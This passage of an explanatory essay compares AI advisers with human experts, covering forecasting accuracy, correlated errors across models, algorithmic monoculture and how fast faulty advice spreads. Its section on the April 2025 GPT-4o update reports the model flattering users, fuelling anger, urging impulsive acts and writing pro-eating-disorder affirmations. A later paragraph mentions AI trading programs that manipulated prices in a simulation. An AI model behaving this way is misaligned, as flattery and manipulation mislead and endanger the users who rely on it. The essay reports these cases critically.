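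The gap between AI alone and people using AI was widest among the general public. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full descriptions. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right one of the models' suggestions.

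This weakens many impressive results for AI in medicine, because a written case already contains the facts that a doctor would have to get by questioning and examining the patient. All three trials also used models much weaker than today's. A newer model might ask better questions, so the 35% is not necessarily a lasting limit.

Trials with real patients have been more encouraging, though the AI in them worked alongside clinicians. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a study of 39,849 patient visits, published by Korom and colleagues in 2025. The AI checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes, but they could ignore the alerts. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were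 not significantly more or less likely to report feeling better. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result.

The strongest medical evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

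For this task, there is good evidence that AI advice has not added risk on average. But the software does one narrow job and a radiologist still reads every scan, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbots that give general medical advice unsupervised.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals researchers have studied. They make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as Gardner and Tetlock note in their essay for Cato Unbound. They already work with powerful computer models, so a new AI model has to beat people who have excellent tools.

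Google DeepMind's hurricane model has predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the two for the 2026 season up to September 6. He found that the model's path forecasts were up to 30% better at five days ahead, and its forecasts of storms' strength were about as good. AFP (November 2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reported that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day could be very valuable to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

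The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. Its forecasters would probably have predicted storm paths more accurately that season by copying the model, much as the doctors in the first GPT-4 trial would have done better by following its diagnoses. But part of a season contains few storms, and average accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model would predict a rare storm that behaves unlike any in its training data. The center's forecasters may be worth keeping just for such a storm, even if they make the ordinary forecasts slightly worse.

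### Economists, pandemic advisers and intelligence analysts

Governments also rely on forecasts of recessions, which are rarer than hurricanes and harder to define. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined economic growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the consensus of private economists had predicted only five of the 153 that occurred. Economists usually realised that a recession year would differ from other years, but underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over.

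Official forecasters, such as those at international organisations, made almost identical predictions and missed the same recessions, so consulting both groups would have helped little.

Economists' failure to predict recessions is easy to overlook because recessions are rare. They occurred in roughly a tenth of the years studied, so an economist who never predicted one would have been correct about 90% of the time but useless as a source of warning. AI advisers could build a reassuring record in the same way. They are too new, and have been tested in too few recessions, for a fair comparison with the economists.

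Scientific advice can fail in ways that are harder to measure. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans concentrated on influenza. It concluded that "groupthink" had often undermined the advice. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and faced too little outside challenge, while ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not question it enough. The Inquiry recommended that outside groups routinely test official assumptions.

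A further report, in November 2025, described the response to the pandemic as "too little, too late". Citing modelling, it said a lockdown one week earlier could have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions. Ministers and scientists were both responsible for the delay. The Inquiry could not test what a different adviser would have said in early 2020, and an AI trained on the official plans of the time might have repeated their emphasis on influenza.

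Government experts can also do very well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence analysts' real reports. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and more policy-relevant ones, but they rarely hedged with a probability between 40% and 60%.

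These results contrast sharply with Tetlock's, but differences between the studies may explain much of the gap. Tetlock chose the questions for his experts, while the Canadian forecasts came from the analysts' own reports, which may have contained more questions they could answer. The analysts were also doing their jobs rather than filling in a survey, and colleagues would read and question what they wrote. Governments get their advice under conditions closer to these, so Tetlock's averages may understate the human baseline. No published comparison tests an AI system on the same 1,514 questions.

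### What the scores leave out

Most of this evidence concerns questions whose answers are known within days or months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but researchers will have to wait years to score the longest-range forecasts. A government deciding whether to build nuclear power stations or sign an arms treaty needs advice about the coming decades, and neither people nor AI systems have much of a record of forecasting that far ahead.

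The Brier score also gives little weight to mistakes about rare disasters. On average, reporting the wrong probability worsens the score by the square of the error. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and an adviser puts it at 0.1%. The adviser has understated the danger tenfold, but the expected penalty is only 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 60% when the right answer is 50% adds an expected penalty of 0.01, more than 120 times as much. An adviser, whether a superforecaster or an AI, could therefore top a forecasting table while being dangerously wrong about the most serious risks.

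Large collections of human forecasts may have a related weakness, systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms found this bias, although the forecasts generally matched how often events happened.

Decision-makers also usually need to know what will happen if they choose one policy rather than another. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect it to improve gradually.

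Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helped them win, in which case the forecast doesn't show the effect of voting for them. An adviser has to distinguish causation from correlation, and ordinary forecasting questions don't test that ability.

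Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. His example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Officials deciding how to regulate AI would have received poor advice from either kind of forecaster.

Governments could learn more by tracking how accurate their own advisers are, but few do. Gardner and Tetlock recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned his superiors, they told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Gardner and Tetlock complain that corporations and governments still spend heavily on forecasts and almost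 nothing on checking their accuracy.

Keeping score would help less with advice on rare crises, because a government can make its choice only once and may never find out whether the advice it rejected was better. Researchers have tried AI in simulated nuclear crises, but cannot check its recommendations against what would have happened in a real one. The Forecasting Research Institute is attempting a similar test with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can measure whether an AI correctly predicts the effects of that decision.

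## Whether AI advisers make the same mistakes

A second opinion is useful only if the second adviser can be right when the first is wrong. Average accuracy does not measure this. Ten people and ten AI systems could have the same forecasting scores even if the people were wrong on different questions and the AI systems were all wrong on the same ones.

### What several opinions are worth

Error correlation is a measure of how far advisers go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose *n* advisers have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of them has the same error correlation, ρ. If someone averages their answers, the variance of the error is

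*σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n*

When ρ is 0, this is σ²/*n*, so ten advisers cut the variance to a tenth. When ρ is higher, the group does only as well as a smaller number of fully independent advisers would. That smaller number is the effective number of advisers:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

| Error correlation | Three advisers are worth | Ten are worth | An unlimited number is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
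| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The ceiling in the last column is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between advisers. At a correlation of 0.77, the ceiling is about 1.3, so a minister would learn less from any number of these advisers than from two independent ones.

AI advisers whose errors are correlated can still be the better choice if each is accurate enough. For example, if people's errors correlate at 0.2 and AI systems' errors at 0.77, the average of three AI estimates is more accurate than the average of three human estimates when each AI's error variance is less than about 55% of each person's. This calculation leaves out any bias that all the advisers share, which averaging cannot remove.

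### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events that people had already forecast on Metaculus. These models are about two years old. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though the models came from three different companies. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this was most suspected hardly changed the result.

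The comparison with people is flawed because forecasters' errors, as Spiro measures them, can correlate even when nobody has made a mistake. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. All forecasters share the same outcome, so luck pushes their errors in the same direction. Suppose two people forecast a series of fair coin flips and both correctly give heads a 50% chance each time. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so their errors correlate perfectly.

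Now suppose each forecaster says either 40% or 60%, at random and independently of the other. Their mistakes are unrelated, but their errors still have a correlation of 0.96, because the coin adds 0.25 to the variance of each error and their own mistakes add only 0.01. The formula correctly implies that a second forecaster would hardly improve the score here, but that is because nobody can predict a coin, not because the forecasters share mistakes.

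One way to remove the luck is to compare each forecast with a good estimate of the probability instead of with the outcome. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked people to forecast matches at the 2018 football World Cup and measured each person's error against the probability implied by the betting odds.

Spiro's figures allow a similar rough correction. The combined forecasts of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the users' forecasts were the right probabilities, luck accounts for about half of the variance in the models' errors. Removing that luck leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent advisers.

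Spiro's method should also be applied to people. If human forecasters were as accurate as these models, and their own mistakes had a correlation of 0.2, the method would give them a correlation of about 0.6. The comparison would then be 0.77 for AI against 0.6 for people, which is much less alarming than 0.77 against 0.2. This correction is crude. Metaculus users could follow the news, while the models got only the question and some background, so part of the remaining gap may exist because the models were all unaware of the same events.

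Spiro took the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick about averaging the best judges in a crowd, rather than calculating it from these 568 questions. A fair comparison would require calculating the correlation between individual Metaculus users on the same questions and in the same way.

Other research does support low correlations among ordinary people, at least on trivia. In another experiment, Keck and Tang asked 152 people to guess the dates of 40 historical events. Among people given no special instructions, errors had an average correlation of 0.16. Individually, these people missed by 186 years on average, while the average guess of 48 of them missed by 79. By the formula, those 48 people are equivalent to about 5.6 independent ones. Averaging divides the typical error by the square root of that number, so the predicted miss is 78 years. The formula was less accurate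 for people who had to answer by intuition within seven seconds. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, so it predicted a miss of 61 years, but their average guess missed by 82.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of luck, because their answers are fixed in advance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

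Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If a hospital replaced two mediocre systems with two excellent ones, each might therefore make fewer mistakes, but the second might catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion was an error, but Creel and Hellman object to this kind of exclusion on moral grounds. Shared rejections seem to depend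 on the task. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person.

### How much agreement is too much?

Even unrelated models would tend to agree, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. Suppose two models answer each question on a test independently. Half the questions are easy, and each model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and each model gets 10% of them right. Both models score 50%. Based on those scores alone, we would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on half the questions, but this would happen on 82% of them.

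*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much this matters. Its first experiment reanalysed the two leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The experiment treated every answer option as a separate item so that the method could also account for tempting wrong answers. It then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates predicted. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

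The second experiment gives a reason to doubt that the models' mistakes are as independent as they seem. The method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If all the models in the sample share a blind spot, the method will classify the questions they miss as hard, and their shared mistakes will look like independent failures on difficult questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from Helm, the models appeared almost unrelated. Their similarity showed up as the researchers added models from other companies.

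The researchers also tried this with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should therefore behave alike. The forests looked unrelated when analysed by themselves. Their similarity showed up only after the researchers added other kinds of program and 25 artificial ones that succeeded or failed at random.

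Jo and colleagues conclude that Helm cannot settle the question, because its models may be too similar for what they share to show up. They do find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models clustered more by who built them than by which subjects they were good at. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain any pattern of agreement without monoculture. So researchers have to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement not to count as monoculture.

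For someone who needs advice, the cause of a shared error matters mainly when she decides whom to ask next. If three AI systems all miss a tumour, the harm to the patient is the same whether the scan was hard to read or the systems had the same blind spot. But a radiologist may see the tumour if only AI systems find the scan hard, and will probably miss it too if the scan is hard for everyone.

### Newer models

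The evidence so far comes mostly from old models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent ones on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a question. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not help much, since they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

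Question difficulty explained little of this. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the performance of five weaker, openly available models. After they adjusted for it, the average correlation among six leading models stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. However, weaker models may be a poor guide to what strong models find hard. Mistakes in the answer key could also have raised the correlation. If models score 92%, a key that is wrong on 4 questions in 100 could account for half of their apparent errors, and the models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

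The leading models' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the weaker models. Adding the five weaker models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same dataset, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven models. Adding weaker advisers may therefore introduce more mistakes than their independence helps correct.

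### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Besides reducing the benefit of asking again, sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. They prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both used human evaluators. The first condition is that when two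 independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

For example, suppose there are three applicants, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

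| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether or not its rival switches. But once both have switched, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it began with. When the algorithm underrates a good applicant, both firms now pass her over, whereas a separate human evaluator might have noticed her.

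The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best applicant first about 61% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552, and in another with three applicants, the loss is about 4%. Under one common ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. But Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if hiring a bad applicant is worse than hiring nobody, the firms' total gain can turn into a loss.

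Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their advisers selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. The result holds for any number of firms and advisers, provided that no applicant has a negative value and each adviser is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. They call the result reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half the achievable value.

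The theorem applies to advice about things that people compete for, such as job applicants, investments or research projects to fund. It is less relevant to medicine, because one patient's correct diagnosis does not prevent another patient from getting one.

### Human experts can share an error too

Several human advisers can also make the same mistake. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

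The commission found that nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. When several agencies base a judgment on the same false report, they are in effect one adviser. Analysts also assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they could treat a lack of evidence as a sign that it had hidden them well.

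The agencies disagreed on some points. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for rockets, not for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The government had some independent advice but did not act on it. AI systems that disagreed with one another would not by themselves have prevented the government from disregarding such advice.

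*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models an expert as someone who weighs several pieces of evidence, somewhat inconsistently, to reach a judgment. The correlation between two experts' judgments then depends on how many pieces of evidence there are, how closely these are related, how the experts weigh them and how consistent the experts are. The relation between the pieces of evidence is central, because experts who weigh the evidence very differently will still agree if it all points the same way. The model covers agreement in general, not only shared mistakes, so experts who agree may all be right.

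This helps explain why people guessing dates make nearly unrelated errors while professionals often make related ones. Private and official economists, for example, worked from largely the same statistics and missed the same recessions. The explanation may also apply to AI. Spiro suggests that models make similar errors because they learn from much of the same internet text, have similar designs and go through similar training on human feedback. A fair baseline for a panel of AI systems is therefore a panel of real experts, who also share evidence and assumptions, and whose errors may have a correlation well above 0.2.

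### Whether AI errors overlap with human ones

An AI can be an excellent check on people, even if all AI systems are alike, as long as it makes mistakes on different cases than people do. Radpour (2026) makes this case for laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. Suppose a researcher detects 80% of hazards and an AI detects 70%. If their misses are unrelated, adding the AI reduces the share of hazards missed from 20% to 6%, even though the AI is worse than the researcher.

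That calculation depends on the researcher's misses being unrelated to the AI's, which Radpour assumes but does not measure. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the two together overlook about 11.5% of hazards. If the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses, they overlook 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

Radpour expects little overlap between human and AI mistakes because people miss hazards when they are tired or concentrating on something else, and an AI does not get tired. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but much less so for errors that people learned from textbooks, since the AI learned from the same textbooks. The evidence from decisions by people and AI is discouraging, because the human tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' study did badly when the AI was wrong.

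Spiro also found signs that AI models inherit human biases. Before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus users overestimated the chances of the technology events in the study by an average of 25 percentage points. The AI models overestimated such events by the same amount. Across five subjects, human bias and AI bias had a correlation of 0.87. For questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was −0.28, but the change was not statistically significant.

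Five subjects is a very small sample, and the shared-outcome problem may have affected this result too. Only 16 of the technology questions came from before ChatGPT. If unusually few of the events in those questions happened, both people and AI would look too optimistic about technology even if their forecasts were reasonable. Models trained on human writing probably do pick up human biases, but this result is weak evidence of how many.

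If people copy AI, their errors could also come to resemble AI errors, and the check would disappear. Spiro looked for this in Metaculus users' forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards those of the AI models, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users also forecast these questions much better than the models did, so they had less reason to copy an AI than most people have.

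AI and human judgments sometimes differ sharply. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 models transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. The models agreed with one another more than with the trained experts who had rated the same lessons. But their ratings were often higher for teachers whose pupils learned less, and combining several models made this worse. A school that treated the models' agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in bad advice. Switching models or rewording the request would not have helped much, because those choices accounted for only about 15% of the mismatch between the ratings and what pupils learned.

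An AI is a useful check on human experts only if it is right in a fair share of the cases where they are wrong, not if it merely disagrees with them. Broomell and Budescu's model suggests that its chance of doing so depends heavily on the evidence it gets. An AI that read only the agencies' reports on Iraq in 2002 would have had little chance of discovering that Curveball was lying. An investigator who questioned him might have found out, even with worse judgment than the analysts or the AI.

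## How far and how fast a mistake spreads

The harm from a shared error depends on how many decisions it reaches and how long it lasts. Scale is the number of decisions that one fault affects. Speed is how soon the fault reaches those decisions and how soon someone corrects it. AI may be worse than human experts on scale but better on correction. Roughly,

*bad decisions = decisions per day × share affected × days until correction*

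Suppose an AI system advises on 20 million decisions a day, and a faulty update makes 2% of them wrong until the developer withdraws it four days later. That makes 1.6 million bad decisions. Now suppose a professional body publishes a guideline with the wrong dose for a drug. Doctors consult it for only 2,000 decisions a day and get a quarter of them wrong as a result, but nobody corrects the guideline for ten years. That makes about 1.8 million bad decisions.

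The AI fault causes 800 times as many bad decisions per day, but the guideline does more harm in total if each bad decision is equally harmful. If the developer had taken five days to withdraw the update, the AI would have caused 2 million bad decisions and done more harm than the guideline.

The totals don't show timing. If each bad decision sends someone to hospital unnecessarily, a health service could probably cope with 500 extra visits a day for ten years, but not with 400,000 a day for four days. But hospitals would notice the 400,000 at once, which is one reason such a fault might last only four days.

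The formula also assumes that a fault starts everywhere on the same day. A new guideline usually spreads gradually as doctors read it and change their habits, so later adopters can see any bad results among the first before they switch. An AI update can reach every user before anyone has seen its results.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

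OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

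OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Although some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a sensible attempt to limit the scale of any mistake, since it exposed few people to the new model. But it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem, and a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well on those.

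OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see problems in the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days. Free users got the old model back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, April 29.

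About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them acted on bad advice, but if one in a thousand made a single bad decision because of the update, that would be 500,000 in less than a week. Most of those people would not have known that ChatGPT had changed, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

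OpenAI changed its model's advice to a great many people over a weekend and changed it back by Tuesday, which no human profession could have done. It had kept an earlier version of the model, so it could switch everyone back without having to persuade anyone. If therapists took to flattering their patients, their professional bodies might need years to retrain them, and some would ignore the retraining.

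However, this quick recovery depended on users being able to see the fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted in Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification prohibited sycophancy, so there was little to dispute once people complained. A milder fault might have survived, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, and the reversal removed only what the update had added. The same control that let OpenAI repair the model for all users at once would also let a company or government alter it deliberately.

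OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes should shorten the next episode of sycophancy, but they will help less with a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

### Shared suppliers in government

How far a fault spreads also depends on how many institutions buy advice from the same supplier. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools at the UK's Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, depend on models from US companies. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complains that the public sector depends on a few large technology providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that ministers seem "worryingly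 comfortable" with this.

Public bodies rely on the largest cloud companies for computing. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95% of more than 1,100 central and local public bodies spent money on these companies in 2023/24, or 99% counting software that runs on the companies' machines.

These figures measure different dangers. If Amazon's machines failed, two departments that rent them would both lose service. But the departments may run different models, so sharing Amazon's machines doesn't mean they would get the same wrong answer. The Cabinet Office figure is more relevant to the problem of shared advice, though "US companies" could mean several suppliers with several models. Having several suppliers would limit how many tools a single faulty update could affect, but it would give less protection against errors that their models share.

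Access to foreign AI models can also end suddenly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes the resulting concern about Britain's reliance on American technology. Losing an adviser is usually less harmful than following a bad one, if officials can still do the work themselves. If their office has stopped training people to do it, they might have to wait or guess.

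Human advice to governments is often concentrated too. A country may have one central bank, one drug regulator and one chief medical officer, and a mistake by any of them can affect the whole population. But another country's regulator can disagree and turn out to be right. That check would weaken if both regulators relied on the same AI model.

### When everyone reacts at once

Financial regulators have studied shared AI more closely than most, because a shared mistake can quickly become a crisis in financial markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. If some banks then failed, there might be no healthy ones left to take over their customers.

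Firms can also cause harm together even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose ten funds hold the same bonds, priced at 100, and each fund that sells pushes the price down by 3. The first to sell gets 100 and the last gets 73. A fund that expects the others to sell is right to sell first, so a rumour can cause a crash even if the bonds are sound. The formula for bad decisions leaves out this harm because each sale was sensible for the fund that made it.

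The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. In a panic, each firm must decide whether to stay in the market or run, and its best choice depends on what it expects others to do. AI systems that process the same information in similar ways may reach the same answer at almost the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could then unfold in minutes or hours, before officials have agreed what is happening. If the ten funds above decide one after another, the central bank has more than a week to step in when each fund takes a day, but less than ten minutes when each takes a minute.

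The same speed can also calm a market. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that if AI systems classify a shock as minor, they may all stay in the market and buy what others are selling, which would stop prices falling sooner than people could. They expect AI to make small disturbances less common but severe crises worse, so a regulator that judged the system by its many quiet days would underestimate how bad a crisis could be.

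People can also panic quickly. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a single day, using their phones and following one another's warnings. Any estimate of the risk that AI adds should therefore use a one-day human bank run as its baseline, rather than the slower runs of the 1930s, when customers queued outside banks.

So far, financial firms have kept AI away from the most dangerous decisions. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that 80% of firms used AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, but only 2% gave them much autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news report that gives these figures, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel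 and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. QA Financial reported that the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates regulators internationally, warned about reliance on a few critical suppliers but also found "apparently limited use" of generative AI "for critical functions".

Keeping a human in charge of each trade limits how fast AI can act, but it does not make the advice more varied. A hundred traders who each approve a sale could still be acting on one flawed estimate of risk. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships the firms reported. Only 24% of firms had a deep understanding of the systems they bought, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. The survey is small, with about 100 full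 responses, and the firms reported on themselves.

Regulators know little about how AI traders would behave together in a real crisis. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations that include "herding", in which many traders copy one another. In a separate simulation at the Wharton business school, AI trading programs that never communicated still ended up manipulating prices, because each kept reacting to the others. Simulations like these can show that such behavior is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen.

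Automatic safeguards can work as fast as the machines. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, computer trading helped drive US share prices down several per cent within minutes. US regulators later found that an exchange's automatic five-second pause in trading a key contract was long enough for prices to start recovering. Exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Most fields that use AI advice have neither an automatic pause nor a way to undo what people have already done on that advice.

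### Twenty-one months to say "airborne"

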